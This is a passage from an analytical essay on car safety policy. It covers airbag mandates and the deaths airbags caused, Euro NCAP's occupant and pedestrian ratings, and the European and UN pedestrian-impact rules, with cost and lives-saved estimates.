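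An example with invented numbers shows why price mattered so much. Suppose a driver would pay $200 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, and has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying at the wheel over the life of the car. NHTSA estimated in 2001 that airbags alone reduce driver deaths by 14%, so the airbag would remove a 1.4-in-10,000 chance of death and be worth $280 to this driver. The driver would refuse Ford's airbag at $815 and narrowly refuse it at $295.

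### Whether carmakers needed the law

In December 1991 Congress passed a law that specifically required airbags for both front seats in cars and light trucks (including vans, pickups and SUVs). All light trucks had to comply from the 1999 model year, and cars had an earlier deadline.

Carmakers were well ahead of this schedule. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags and 63% had them for both the driver and front passenger. Carmakers knew by then that the law was coming, so these figures alone can't show what they would have done without it. But their earlier plans also suggest that the law probably made little difference to driver airbags. Chrysler, for example, had announced driver airbags for many of its vans and minivans before NHTSA finished its rule on automatic restraints in light trucks. The law may have mattered more for passenger airbags in light trucks, because only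 18% of new light trucks had them in 1995.

The earlier regulation is much harder to dismiss as unnecessary. Carmakers repeatedly promised airbags when the government proposed a rule, then reduced or dropped their plans when the government delayed or weakened it. In 1981, with a rule in force that accepted either airbags or automatic belts, they chose automatic belts for nearly every car. Albaum argues that airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support, including federal contracts that helped keep a small airbag industry alive. He is not a neutral source, because he had been an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag requirements and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported his study. But the carmakers' production plans support his argument.

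Dole's rule also changed buyers' options, since a car without an airbag needed some other automatic restraint. Ford's motorized belts added $150 to the cost of a car. Suppose an airbag costs $300 and a buyer values it at $200. The buyer would turn it down without the rule, but would choose it if the alternative were a $150 automatic belt the buyer considered useless, because the airbag is a net loss of only $100. Many buyers did dislike automatic belts, so some of the demand for airbags in the early 1990s probably came from people who would not have bought an airbag without the rule.

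Arnould and Grabowski had found very high ratios of benefits to costs for automatic belts but much more mixed results for airbags, so value for money alone does not explain why buyers preferred airbags.

Europe's experience partly supports the market explanation. Airbags spread there in the 1990s though no law required them, and by 1995 observers expected 40% to 50% of new European cars to have one for the driver. But Mercedes had sold few airbags in Europe in the early 1980s, and demand rose only after magazines reported how well they were working. By then, American drivers had tried them on a large scale. Side airbags are better evidence. They weren't required anywhere when Volvo introduced them on a 1995 model and other carmakers soon followed, although the industry had learned by then that airbags could sell.

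The most plausible account is that regulation kept carmakers from abandoning airbags before buyers could see them work, and that carmakers then supplied them faster than the law required. Without the threat of a rule, airbags might still have spread from luxury cars to cheaper ones, as antilock brakes did, but probably years later.

A slower, purely voluntary rollout would also have reached the wrong people first. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. Regulators had wanted airbags for people who didn't wear seat belts, and those people seem unlikely to have paid extra for them.

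Winston and colleagues also found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. The finding is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's estimate of a 14% reduction in driver deaths. Part of the explanation may be that airbags prevent serious injuries while causing minor ones. In a 1994 study of crashes with at least $5,000 of damage, State Farm's researchers found that drivers whose airbags had inflated were 35% less likely to have moderate or severe injuries than drivers with belts only, but somewhat more likely to be injured at all.

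### The children and drivers whom airbags killed

By June 1998, federal investigators had linked 105 deaths in low-speed crashes to airbags. Sixty-one of the dead were infants or children. Most of the children had been riding in the front seat without a belt, and most of the infants were in rear-facing seats, which placed them right in front of the bag. Another 40 of the dead were drivers. Thirty of them were women, 12 of whom were no taller than 5'2".

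They had been too close to a bag that opened too forcefully. The federal crash test caused much of the problem, because it required carmakers to show that the airbag would protect an unbelted occupant, and stopping an unbelted adult takes a powerful bag. Many European carmakers, whose customers mostly wore belts, used driver airbags that were 30% to 50% smaller. Reviews of small numbers of European crashes found none of the serious harm that Americans were seeing, although one theoretical analysis suggested that the smaller bags were also less beneficial.

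Carmakers had warned since the 1970s that airbags could injure children. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety responded in 1975 with a survey of 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls. Only 123 of them, less than 3%, sat where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation, but that share amounts to a lot of children when tens of millions of cars have airbags. Ford cited the same danger when it asked for more time in 1986. The extra time ran out before anyone had a solution, and carmakers installed passenger airbags anyway. They could still have met the federal rule with automatic belts on the passenger side of 1994 cars, so competition for buyers was as much to blame as the law.

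Lomasky (1997), in *Sudden Impact*, objected to the mandate on ethical grounds. He wrote that airbags saved about two dozen lives for each one they took, but that the people they killed were mainly young, old, frail or short. He argued that the law therefore knowingly made one identifiable group safer by endangering another. Albaum compares airbags to vaccines and drugs, which also harm a few of the people who use them. That comparison works for adults, but Lomasky had the better argument on children, because a vaccine is supposed to benefit the group that takes it, and until 1997 passenger airbags killed more children under 13 than they saved.

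Because of the 1991 statute, carmakers could not respond by going back to automatic belts. Their trade association had objected at the time that Congress should set a performance standard and let manufacturers choose the technology. But the airbags' excessive force was largely due to a performance test, which NHTSA was able to change. It allowed less powerful airbags from the 1998 models and let some owners install an on-off switch, while safety groups and carmakers urged parents to put children in the back seat. Deaths caused by airbags fell after 1997, even as more cars had them.

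Some safety groups had feared that weaker bags would protect adults less. A 2003 review by carmakers, government and safety groups found no loss of protection, and most of its analyses showed a small gain. By January 2004, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved about 14,000 people.

When similar fears arose about side airbags, NHTSA asked the industry to write its own test procedures to protect children. Carmakers did so in less than two years, before any case of serious injury had been proven. The voluntary commitment worked, but it helped that the children at risk were usually riding in the cars of the carmakers' own customers.

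## Crash ratings, and what happened when they scored pedestrians too

A buyer can check whether a car has airbags but needs crash ratings to judge whether its body will hold together in a crash. NHTSA started the US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1979 with frontal crash tests at 35 mph, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety runs its own tests. Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997.

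The weak claim is that carmakers became able to sell occupant protection but not pedestrian protection. Euro NCAP provides the best test of this claim because it scored the same cars on both from the start. For twelve years buyers could compare the two scores. If carmakers had neglected pedestrians only because nobody measured the danger, both scores should have risen at similar rates.

### How a crash becomes a star rating

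In a crash test, sensors in the dummies record the forces and accelerations on each part of the body. Engineers compare the readings with limits based on injury research, and the car earns more points for lower readings. The total determines the car's star rating.

For the head, the usual measure is the head injury criterion. In the simplest case, where the head slows at a constant rate, it equals

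*a*²·⁵ × *t*

where *a* is the deceleration in multiples of gravity and *t* is the time in seconds. A head that hits a hood at about 25 mph and stops in 3 inches slows at roughly 80 times gravity for 0.014 seconds, which gives a value of about 800. If the hood gives way twice as far, the deceleration halves and the time doubles, and the value falls to about 280.

In Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests, testers simulate a 25 mph collision by firing head- and leg-shaped impactors at the front of the car, rather than using a whole dummy. According to Paine and three colleagues in *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP*, a car could earn up to 12 points for a child's head, 12 for an adult's head, and 6 each for the upper and lower leg, for a maximum of 36.

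Until 2009 Euro NCAP used almost the same star scale for occupant and pedestrian protection. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), nine to 16 points earned two stars, 25 to 32 earned four, and 33 or more earned five.

Carmakers can raise a score without making the car much safer. In the frontal test, the dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) reports that carmakers generally cleared hazards from those areas but often left them elsewhere, where real people's knees would hit. Euro NCAP therefore inspects the whole area that knees can reach and deducts points for hazards.

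### Whether the scores predict injuries

Crash ratings seem to predict real injuries to occupants fairly well. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* cites an analysis of American head-on collisions from 1978 to 1992, in which drivers of highly rated cars were less likely to die. In Europe, the Swedish road authority and Monash University reported in 2000 that cars with three or four occupant stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than two-star or unrated cars. Each extra star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury.

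Euro NCAP also gave up to three bonus points for seat-belt reminders, which could decide whether a car got four stars or five. By 2008, 70% of new cars sold in the European Union had a reminder for the driver, up from 56% in 2005. Observers in several European countries found that reminders with a light and a loud sound got about 80% of otherwise unbelted drivers to buckle up. The persistent noise achieved much of the same result as the ignition interlock, which American drivers had rejected in the 1970s, without stopping anyone from driving.

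The best evidence on pedestrians comes from German police records. Pastor's *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* covers 7,576 crashes in towns from 2009 to 2011 in which a car with a pedestrian score hit someone aged 6 to 64. A pedestrian hit by a car with 5 points had a 0.58% chance of dying. For a car with 22 points, the chance was 0.37%, or 35% lower, and the chance of a serious injury was 16% lower. Each extra point was associated with about a 2.5% lower risk of death and a 1% lower risk of serious injury.

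These are correlations, and people who buy high-scoring cars may also drive more carefully. Pastor found lower injury risks in cars with larger engines and attributed this to their drivers, so differences between drivers can affect the results.

Even if the whole effect is real, better hoods and bumpers can prevent only a small share of pedestrian deaths. Pastor estimated that if every car in Germany scored 22 points, deaths among pedestrians hit by cars would fall by 6% and serious injuries by 9%. His estimate includes only the kinds of crash he studied, which accounted for a fifth of the deaths. Many of the other deaths were of people over 64 or happened on rural roads, where cars probably hit people too fast for a softer hood to help.

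Paine and colleagues converted five studies to a common scale and concluded that a 10-point improvement goes with about 16% fewer serious injuries. Pastor's data implied 9% fewer, while a Swedish study of 609 crashes implied 22%. Two of the five compared older cars with newer ones without using their scores, so their results also included the effects of other changes, such as the cut in residential speed limits that most Australian states made in 2003. Pastor's lower figure is therefore probably a safer guide.

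### Twelve years of separate scores

When Euro NCAP published its first results, some critics argued that no car could earn four stars for occupant protection, then the maximum. The Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, and carmakers increasingly made five stars their goal for every new model.

Pedestrian protection took much longer. No car earned four pedestrian stars until 2005, when the Citroën C6 did so with an active hood. ETSC calculated how new cars sold in the European Union in 2008 had scored:

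| Stars | Occupant protection | Pedestrian protection |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 53% | none |
| Four | 31% | almost none |
| Three | 7% | 21% |
| Two | 1% | 42% |
| One | none | 29% |

The remaining 8% (roughly) had no rating. On average, the cars earned 88% of the available points for occupant protection but only 36% for pedestrian protection. After a decade of published scores, the pedestrian average was equivalent to two stars, the same rating the average car had for occupant protection when Euro NCAP began testing.

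The comparison is not exact, because a point may be harder to earn in one test than in the other. Euro NCAP also made its pedestrian test stricter in 2002 because carmakers were making so little progress, and many more cars then received one star. But some ordinary cars did well under the stricter rules. In Pastor's list of scores, the 2004 Citroën C4 has 22 points and the 2006 Honda Civic has 24, while the 2004 BMW 5 Series has 2 and the 2003 Audi TT has none.

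Cost does not explain the gap either. Paine and colleagues cite British research from 2006 estimating that the design changes needed to meet an international pedestrian standard would cost €27 for a small family car and €47 for a large SUV. The real cost was apparently much lower than the $200 for a softer hood in the earlier invented example. Still, carmakers had little reason to spend even €27 on something their customers were not asking for.

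Sweden's road authority helped found Euro NCAP, and in 2008 Sweden had the highest share of new cars with five occupant stars, but it ranked second to last for its share with three pedestrian stars. Swedes tended to buy large cars, which protected their occupants well and pedestrians badly. The road authority required five occupant stars for any car it rented, but it had no pedestrian requirement for short rentals and asked for only two pedestrian stars on longer ones.

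The ratings don't explain all of the improvement in occupant protection, because European rules for frontal and side crashes took effect in October 1998, shortly after the ratings began. But carmakers went far beyond the legal minimum. According to ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* (2016), a car that only met the European Union's legal requirements would have received no stars.

Carmakers made a voluntary commitment on pedestrian protection to the European Commission in the early 2000s, and a law covering new models followed in October 2005. Van Ratingen and colleagues complain that the voluntary agreement left out the best available tests and that the industry was unwilling to pay for better front ends. Van Ratingen ran Euro NCAP and most of his co-authors worked for its member organizations, so they had an interest in making the industry's efforts look weak, but the scores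 support them on this point.

Twelve years of published scores are strong evidence that carmakers mainly improved occupant protection, which buyers wanted for themselves, even though buyers could compare cars on pedestrian protection just as easily.

### Counting pedestrians toward the same five stars

By 2007, so many cars had five stars for occupant protection that Euro NCAP's ratings no longer distinguished well between them, and journalists were losing interest. The high occupant scores also drew attention away from the low pedestrian scores. The lack of a good way to reward crash-avoidance technology, such as electronic stability control, finally led Euro NCAP to redesign the system.

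In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with one overall rating of up to five stars. The new rating combined adult occupant protection, child occupant protection, pedestrian protection and "safety assist," which included stability control, speed limiters and seat-belt reminders. Euro NCAP scored each area as a percentage of the available points and took a weighted sum. It also set a minimum for each area, so a car could not make up for a very poor pedestrian score by doing well in the other areas.

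This changes the adoption condition. Let *r* be the amount a buyer will pay for the fifth star. If a car needs a softer hood to earn that star, the hood sells when

*v* + *r* > *c*

In the invented example, if the buyer would pay an extra $250 for a five-star car, the carmaker can add the $200 hood and still make $50 more per car. Pedestrians get the protection even if the buyer doesn't care about them or know that the hood is different, because the rating ties that protection to something the buyer wants.

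How well this works depends on the minimum pedestrian score, which was low at first. Four of the first six cars tested under the new system got five stars, although ETSC reported that only one of the six, the four-star Subaru Impreza, did well on pedestrian protection. In early results published by the British magazine What Car?, the Hyundai Veloster earned five stars with 96% for adult occupants and 49% for pedestrians. A buyer who looked only at the stars would have learned less about pedestrian protection than before 2009.

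MarkLines' *Euro NCAP adds Autonomous Emergency Braking assessment for 2014* reports that Euro NCAP then raised the pedestrian score needed for five stars from 25% in 2009 to 60% in 2012, and that many more models reached 60% because carmakers made special efforts. The 60% requirement would have ruled out five stars for the Veloster, but not for the Ford Ranger, a pickup that had scored 81% for pedestrians in the same set of results.

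Average pedestrian scores rose after 2009, which van Ratingen and colleagues call one of the new rating's most remarkable effects. Carmakers moved stiff parts away from the hood and fitted bumpers that absorb more energy. The BMW 5 Series rose from 2 points for its 2004 version to 28 for its 2010 version, and the Kia Sorento rose from 3 points in 2003 to 16 in 2009. But the Citroën C4 fell from 22 points to 15 between its 2004 and 2010 versions.

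Changes to the test make these scores harder to compare. Van Ratingen and colleagues acknowledge that revised rules made the engineering targets more attainable, but Paine and colleagues found that the 2010 changes generally lowered scores, which may explain some of the C4's decline. A 26-point gain like BMW's is too large to have come mainly from changes in scoring.

Active hoods also became more common. McQuistion and Flanders cite an NHTSA report that found them on about a quarter of the cars Euro NCAP tested in 2014. They were still mostly on expensive cars. In Germany in 2021, 8% of all cars on the road had one, compared with 45% of luxury cars.

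### Separating the rating from the law

A new European pedestrian regulation arrived in 2009, the same year as the combined rating, so either could have caused the improvement. Comparison with Australia partly helps to separate the two, because Australia had no pedestrian law in force. Its government considered adopting the international standard in 2011 but then dropped the idea.

The Australasian program, ANCAP, used the same tests as Euro NCAP, and Paine and colleagues compiled its scores by the year each model was released. The average rose from 7.4 points out of 36 in 2002 to 13.7 in 2009, a gain of 0.9 points a year. It then jumped to 17.9 in 2010 and reached 26.1 in 2017, a gain of about 1.6 points a year since 2009.

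However, most cars sold in Australia are imported, and many are designed to meet European or Japanese rules. ANCAP did not count pedestrian protection toward its own overall rating until 2012, so something else must have caused the jump in 2010. The most likely cause is Europe's combined rating and new regulation, but these had just arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the jump which mattered more.

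The later scores are more informative. A car that barely met the international standard would earn about 18 points. The Australasian average passed that level in 2011 and rose another 8 points over the next six years. A legal minimum can't easily explain the continued rise, although carmakers may have left a safety margin and Europe did tighten its law in stages. The ratings can explain it, since Euro NCAP's 60% requirement was equal to 21.6 points and ANCAP raised its own minimum for most five-star cars from 9.5 points in 2012 to 18.5 in 2014. Paine and colleagues attribute most of the improvement after 2011 to the ratings, which seems right, though two of the four had conducted pedestrian tests for ANCAP.

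Pastor found no significant reduction in injuries from compliance with the 2005 rules, while the Euro NCAP score had a clear effect. This is weaker evidence against the law than it first appears, because he estimated both effects in the same model. If the law led carmakers to build softer hoods, their cars would also have earned higher scores, and the benefit would have appeared in the model as an effect of the score. Pastor warned that the two effects are hard to separate. His result suggests that meeting the legal minimum added little for cars with the same score, but it doesn't rule out that the law reduced injuries.

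McQuistion and Flanders, who reviewed the literature for NHTSA at the Library of Congress, concluded that including pedestrian tests in consumer ratings appears to have influenced the design of new cars in Europe. In the press releases they examined, no carmaker said it had added a pedestrian feature because of the law. This is weak evidence that the law had no effect, because a company gains nothing by advertising that it obeyed a regulation.

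McQuistion and Flanders counted the statements in press releases that connected a safety feature with a good Euro NCAP score or another award. They found eight for active hoods, nearly as many as the releases that mentioned active hoods at all, and 12 for automatic braking, little more than a quarter of the number of releases that mentioned it. Carmakers could advertise automatic braking as useful in itself, but when they mentioned active hoods, they usually had a score to advertise as well. This suggests that they mentioned active hoods more to promote the score than to promote pedestrian safety.

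The European evidence therefore suggests that mandates are not the only way to protect third parties. Carmakers added more pedestrian protection than the law required, even though most buyers had not asked for it.

But Euro NCAP relied on governments as well as the market. The British transport department commissioned its development, and its members include several European governments as well as motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. Someone who cared about pedestrians had to decide to count their safety toward the stars, and a program that answered only to car buyers might have had little reason to do so.

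### Who responded to the stars

Ratings can change cars even if few private buyers read them, because carmakers also care about large customers and bad publicity. After Euro NCAP tested the Lancer and Impreza in 2009, Mitsubishi and Subaru agreed to change which versions of their cars had stability control. From 2012 Euro NCAP counted safety equipment only if it was standard throughout the European Union, which discouraged carmakers from selling versions without it in poorer countries.

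Sales figures are harder to interpret. Five-star cars made up 53% of new cars sold in the European Union in 2008, under the old occupant rating. In 2019 they made up 71% of sales of cars with a valid rating, under a much more demanding system, according to Euro NCAP. These totals don't show whether buyers moved toward safer models or carmakers improved models that people would have bought anyway.

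Company and government purchases provide clearer evidence of demand. Sweden passed a law requiring government bodies to buy or rent only cars with five occupant stars, and Hertz, Avis and Europcar upgraded their Swedish fleets to match the road authority's recommendations. In 2012 the mining company BHP began requiring five-star vehicles for itself and for contractors on its sites. BHP presumably wanted to protect its workers, but by then ANCAP's five stars also required a minimum pedestrian score, so the policy probably also led to softer hoods on the vehicles mining companies typically buy.

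Ratings don't affect a carmaker whose customers don't mind a low score. ETSC's *Europe’s car safety framework needs ‘overhaul’* reports that only about half of the new vehicles sold in 2013 had earned five stars in tests from 2010 to 2013. The Dacia Duster, a popular low-priced SUV, had three stars and did particularly badly in the pedestrian tests. Land Rover and Jeep did about as badly as Dacia on pedestrian protection overall. ETSC argued that Europe relied too much on voluntary testing and too little on regulation. A legal minimum would have covered both the Duster's buyers and anyone they might hit.

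Road deaths in Europe also fell faster among car occupants, whom carmakers had protected first. From 2001 to 2012, deaths among car occupants fell by 55%, while deaths among other road users fell by 41%. Vehicle design is only one possible reason for the difference. Enforcement, roads and behavior also changed, and the second group includes motorcyclists, who benefit little from softer hoods.

### When nearly every car gets five stars

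Euro NCAP gave five stars to 14 of the 17 cars in its 2023 results and four stars to the other three. Among cars sold in the European Union in 2022 with a valid rating, it estimated that 71% had five stars and 17% had four, so 88% had one of the top two of five possible grades.

Euro NCAP has kept making its tests harder, so its many five-star ratings differ from grade inflation at a school, where the same work earns a better grade. According to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*, it typically updates the rules every two years. But it also publishes its plans in advance, and carmakers design new models to meet them, so most new cars still qualify for five stars.

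Bunching at five stars weakens the incentive to do better than the minimum. Suppose the pedestrian requirement for five stars is 60%. A carmaker at 55% has a strong reason to improve, since it would be one of the few without the top rating, but one at 62% gains no extra star by reaching 80%, however many pedestrians that would save. Once most cars have five stars, the rating works more like a minimum standard than a competition, and safety improves mainly when Euro NCAP raises the requirement.

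Higher requirements also take years to reach the road. Of the 27.2 million cars sold in the European Union between January 2018 and October 2019, about half had ratings from before 2016. A car tested in 2015 and one tested in 2019 could both display five stars, although only the second had to meet the newer requirements.

In one batch of results from 2025, 18 of the 23 cars earned five stars, and Motoring World advised readers to compare the percentage scores for each area instead. That is sensible advice for buyers, but it partly undoes the benefit pedestrians get from a combined rating. A buyer who compares percentages can choose the car with the best adult occupant score and ignore the score for people outside the car, just as buyers could before 2009.

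## European rules for pedestrian impact

Euro NCAP based its pedestrian tests on methods that a European research committee published in 1994. European law did not require cars to pass any such test until 2005, and the first legal tests were much easier to pass than the committee's.

### How a car injures a pedestrian

By the late 1960s most people accepted that a car's design affected the safety of its occupants, but few thought the same about pedestrians. McLean (2005), in *Vehicle design for pedestrian protection*, recalls that people commonly assumed that cars ran over the pedestrians they seriously injured, and that the impact was too violent for any practical design change to help.

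McLean and a colleague had already found evidence against the first assumption by investigating collisions in Adelaide, Australia. In 1966 they described what happens when a car hits an adult standing upright.

The bumper strikes the lower leg first. The severity of the injury depends partly on how much of the person's weight that leg is carrying. Almost immediately, the front edge of the hood then hits the hip or upper thigh. If the car is going fast enough, the body pivots over that edge until the head and chest hit the hood, the windshield or the windshield frame. The head lands farther back at higher speeds.

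At even higher speeds, the pedestrian's legs swing up and over and may hit the back of the roof. Otherwise, the car passes underneath and the person falls onto the road behind it. If the driver brakes, the car slows much faster than the pedestrian, who slides forward off the hood and lands on the road in front of the car.

An adult hit by an ordinary car usually goes over it rather than under it. The bumper and hood therefore cause many of the injuries, and engineers can change both, though they can do little about the final fall to the road.

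### Making the front softer

Raising the hood gives a pedestrian's head more room to stop before it reaches the engine, but it changes how the car looks. McQuistion and Flanders collect examples from the car press. A higher hood on the BMW 7 Series led to other styling changes, and Audi had to round off the sharp edges of an A3 concept car. Mercedes-Benz kept the boxy look of its G-Class off-roader by giving it a thicker bumper that reached closer to the ground, while some other carmakers stopped making similar vehicles.

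Bumpers needed similar changes. A hard bumper at knee height bends the knee sideways, and the joint isn't built to bend that way. Carmakers used softer materials and lowered the front of the car so that it pushes the shin along with the knee.

An active hood allows a low front and still provides space under the hood in a crash. But the car needs sensors that can detect a leg hitting the bumper, and a mechanism that lifts the hood before the pedestrian's head hits it. The 2013 Volvo V40 had both an active hood and an airbag for pedestrians.

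The British estimate was €27 for a small family car and €47 for a large SUV, but the engineering was harder than those figures suggest. The estimate also left out the cost of a design that customers might find less attractive, which may have worried carmakers more.

### Testing a hood with an artificial head

The European Experimental Vehicles Committee (EEVC) wrote the tests. Like other research groups, it chose to test parts of the car separately instead of driving a car into a dummy. A dummy rarely lands the same way twice, and testers would need a range of dummies to represent everyone from children to adults. Researchers also doubted that dummies moved enough like people.

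In the EEVC's tests, a machine fires an artificial leg (the lower legform) at the bumper, an upper legform at the edge of the hood, and child and adult headforms at the top of the hood. The tests simulate a car traveling at 40 km/h (about 25 mph). The knee of the lower legform must not bend sideways by more than 15 degrees or shear by more than 6 mm, and the top of the shin must not accelerate at more than 150 times gravity. The bending moment on the upper legform must stay below 220 newton-meters, roughly what a 22 kg weight produces when hung from the end of a one-meter bar.

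For the head, the EEVC set a limit of 1,000 on the head injury criterion (HIC). The full formula is

HIC = the largest value of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*²·⁵

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are any two moments during the impact, in seconds, and *A* is the head's average acceleration between them, in multiples of gravity. A computer tries different pairs of moments and keeps the highest result. This catches a short, violent spike that an average over the whole impact would hide, such as when the hood bottoms out on the engine.

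If the head slows at a constant rate, the formula reduces to the simple version used for crash ratings, *a*²·⁵ × *t*. It is then possible to work out how much room a hood needs. A head that arrives at speed *v* and stops in distance *d* slows at *v*²/2*d* and takes 2*d*/*v* seconds to stop. Substituting these gives

HIC = *v*⁴ / (*g*²·⁵ × (2*d*)¹·⁵)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h, meeting the limit of 1,000 takes at least 6.8 cm of crush space, or 2.7 inches. Real hoods need more, because they do not resist evenly.

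HIC rises with the fourth power of speed. With the same stopping distance of 6.8 cm, a head that hits at 60 km/h instead of 40 would have a HIC of about 5,000. This is one reason softer hoods prevent only a small share of deaths. For the same reason, a small reduction in the test speed makes the test much easier.

### A promise instead of a law

The EEVC's first working group on pedestrians began in 1982, and a second took over at the end of 1987 to write the pedestrian protection tests. A third group began reviewing the tests in 1997 and concluded that they needed no further validation. Europe still had no law on pedestrian protection by then.

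The third group also suggested ways to introduce the tests gradually. A law could cover part of the hood first and the rest later, start with looser limits and tighten them, or start with only some of the tests. For the last option, the group wanted head tests first, with priority for children's heads.

Carmakers offered the European Commission a voluntary commitment in place of legislation. As van Ratingen and colleagues complained, it left out the best available tests. Few buyers would have noticed if a carmaker fell short of the commitment, since they can't tell a soft hood from a stiff one by looking.

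The European Parliament wanted a law. A law matters more in Europe than it might elsewhere because authorities there must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, so failing a legal test can keep a car off the market.

In June 2002 the Parliament also asked the Commission to propose a ban on rigid bull bars sold as accessories. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It clearly has a negative *e*, because it shields the owner's car and can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. But Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) had shown that manufacturers could build bull bars that passed tests at 40 km/h. The Commission therefore proposed a test for all bull bars, including a HIC limit of 1,000 for a child's head.

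Australia also had a standard for bull bars, but it used a speed of 30 km/h and a limit of 1,500. By the formula above, a bar could meet it with about a third of the crush space.

### What the directive required

In 2003 the European Union adopted Directive 2003/102/EC after long negotiations among the Commission, governments and the car industry. According to the Commission, cars were then killing about 8,000 pedestrians and cyclists a year in Europe and injuring 300,000.

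The directive had two phases. In the first, from 2005, new types of car had to pass one head test and one leg test. The head test used a child headform at 35 km/h, not 40. HIC had to stay below 1,000 on two-thirds of the hood but could reach 2,000 on the rest. Carmakers also had to fire an adult headform at the windshield, but they only had to record the result and compare it with an HIC of 1,000, not meet a limit.

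The child headform also weighed 3.5 kg instead of the EEVC's 2.5 kg. If a hood pushes back on both with the same force, the lighter head slows 40% faster and its HIC is about 66% higher, so the heavier head was easier to protect as long as it didn't reach the engine. Two international research groups had chosen the same weight, so this was not necessarily a concession to carmakers.

Japan introduced its own rule for new passenger cars in September 2005 and gave SUVs and some other vehicles two more years. The rule required tests with child and adult headforms, but at only 32 km/h, and it included no leg test. The angle of impact depended on whether the vehicle was shaped like a sedan, an SUV or a van.

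Applying the formula to each head test shows how much the requirements differed:

| Head test | Speed | HIC limit | Minimum crush space |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEVC proposal | 40 km/h | 1,000 | 6.8 cm |
| EU first phase, two-thirds of the hood | 35 km/h | 1,000 | 4.8 cm |
| EU first phase, the other third | 35 km/h | 2,000 | 3.0 cm |
| Draft UN standard, as of 2005 | 32 km/h | 1,000 | 3.8 cm |

Lowering Europe's test speed by 5 km/h therefore cut the space a hood needed by 30%, and the higher limit on the other third of the hood cut it by more than half.

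The second phase was supposed to close this gap. From 2010, new types of car would have to pass four tests based on the EEVC's, with a HIC limit of 1,000 everywhere on the test area for both children and adults. All new cars would have to comply within another five years.

But the directive let the Commission propose changes if other measures could protect pedestrians at least as well. The main candidate was brake assist, which applies the brakes fully when it detects a driver trying to make an emergency stop.

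This was a reasonable idea. If brake assist cuts the speed of an impact from 40 to 35 km/h, HIC falls by 41% with no change to the hood. Brake assist can also protect people whose heads would hit the windshield frame, where a softer hood does not help. But it does nothing for a pedestrian the driver never sees, while a soft hood works whether or not the driver brakes.

TRL, which had developed the legform in the EEVC's tests, studied whether production cars could meet the second-phase requirements. Like parts of the industry, it favored relaxing some of them because they were too difficult technically.

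Regulation 78/2009 replaced the directive and settled the argument largely on these terms. It made brake assist compulsory and set easier impact tests than the EEVC had proposed. Euro NCAP's ratings give a rough idea of the difference. In the early 2000s, a point on the hood earned full marks if its HIC at 40 km/h was no higher than 1,000, the EEVC's limit. Paine and colleagues estimated that a car that only just met the later international standard would earn about half the available points, although Euro NCAP had changed its scoring by then.

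### The windshield

The EEVC's third working group also reported in 1998 that its tests missed the windshield and the pillars beside it, which were important sources of injury. It found that the edge of the hood caused a smaller proportion of injuries on modern streamlined cars, and it recommended more research.

Regulation 2019/2144 enlarged the head-impact zone to include the windshield. The larger zone applied to new types of car from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026. The regulation also requires automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. AEB must now respond to pedestrians and cyclists as well as other vehicles.

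Europe took more than 25 years to act on a weakness that its own experts had identified, while Euro NCAP typically updates its tests every two years. Unlike a law, which every carmaker must be able to meet, a rating can set a target that only a few cars meet at first.

### The UN standards

When national tests differ, carmakers may have to change a hood that passes in one country so that it passes in another. Japan proposed a common standard at the United Nations, and a working group on it first met in 2002.

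The group left brake assist and similar systems out of the draft because its members were mainly experts in the effects of impacts. It also left out the upper leg test, because the results contradicted what investigators saw in many real accidents. Members disagreed about the lower leg too, with some strongly preferring a flexible legform from Japan to TRL's rigid one.

*Improving Pedestrian Safety*, by the German carmakers' association VDA, dates the resulting Global Technical Regulation No. 9 to 2009. The regulation's second phase adopted the flexible legform, which became mandatory at the end of 2017. A companion rule, UN Regulation 127, lets participating countries accept each other's approvals, so a carmaker can have its hood tested once and sell the car in all of them.

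This form of mutual recognition doesn't weaken protection, because every country involved uses the same test. The European Union now applies its pedestrian requirements through Regulation 127.

### What the rules cost and how many lives they saved

Europeans bought about 15 million new cars a year in the late 2010s. At €27 to €47 per car, softer fronts would cost roughly €400 million to €700 million a year.

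Pastor estimated that deaths among pedestrians hit by cars in Germany would fall by 6% if every car scored 22 points, which is somewhat better than the international standard requires. If the same reduction applied to the 8,000 deaths a year that the Commission reported, it would save 480 lives a year, at a cost of €0.8 million to €1.5 million each. This estimate is too optimistic because the 8,000 deaths included cyclists, and Pastor studied only pedestrians. If the effect were half as large, each life saved would cost €1.7 million to €2.9 million.

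Even the higher figure looks acceptable once serious injuries are included, because they far outnumber deaths and Pastor expected them to fall by 9%. So the pedestrian rules probably pass the test of *v* + *e* > *c*, but softer hoods are less of a bargain than their low price might suggest.

Pedestrian deaths in Europe fell by 37% from 2004 to 2013, the period in which the rules took effect. McQuistion and Flanders caution that it is hard to prove how much of the decline the rules caused.

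The rules can't have caused most of the decline in deaths. If deaths would be only 6% lower in a country where every car scored 22 points, softer fronts could explain at most about a sixth of the decline. Even that assumes every car on the road had a softer front, and in 2013 many still dated from before the rules. The directive initially covered only new types, and a model counted as new only if it differed from its predecessor in front of the windshield pillars, so a carmaker could keep selling an old design for years.

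Deaths among car occupants were also falling, and faster than deaths among other road users, so changes to hoods were not the main reason European roads became safer in those years.

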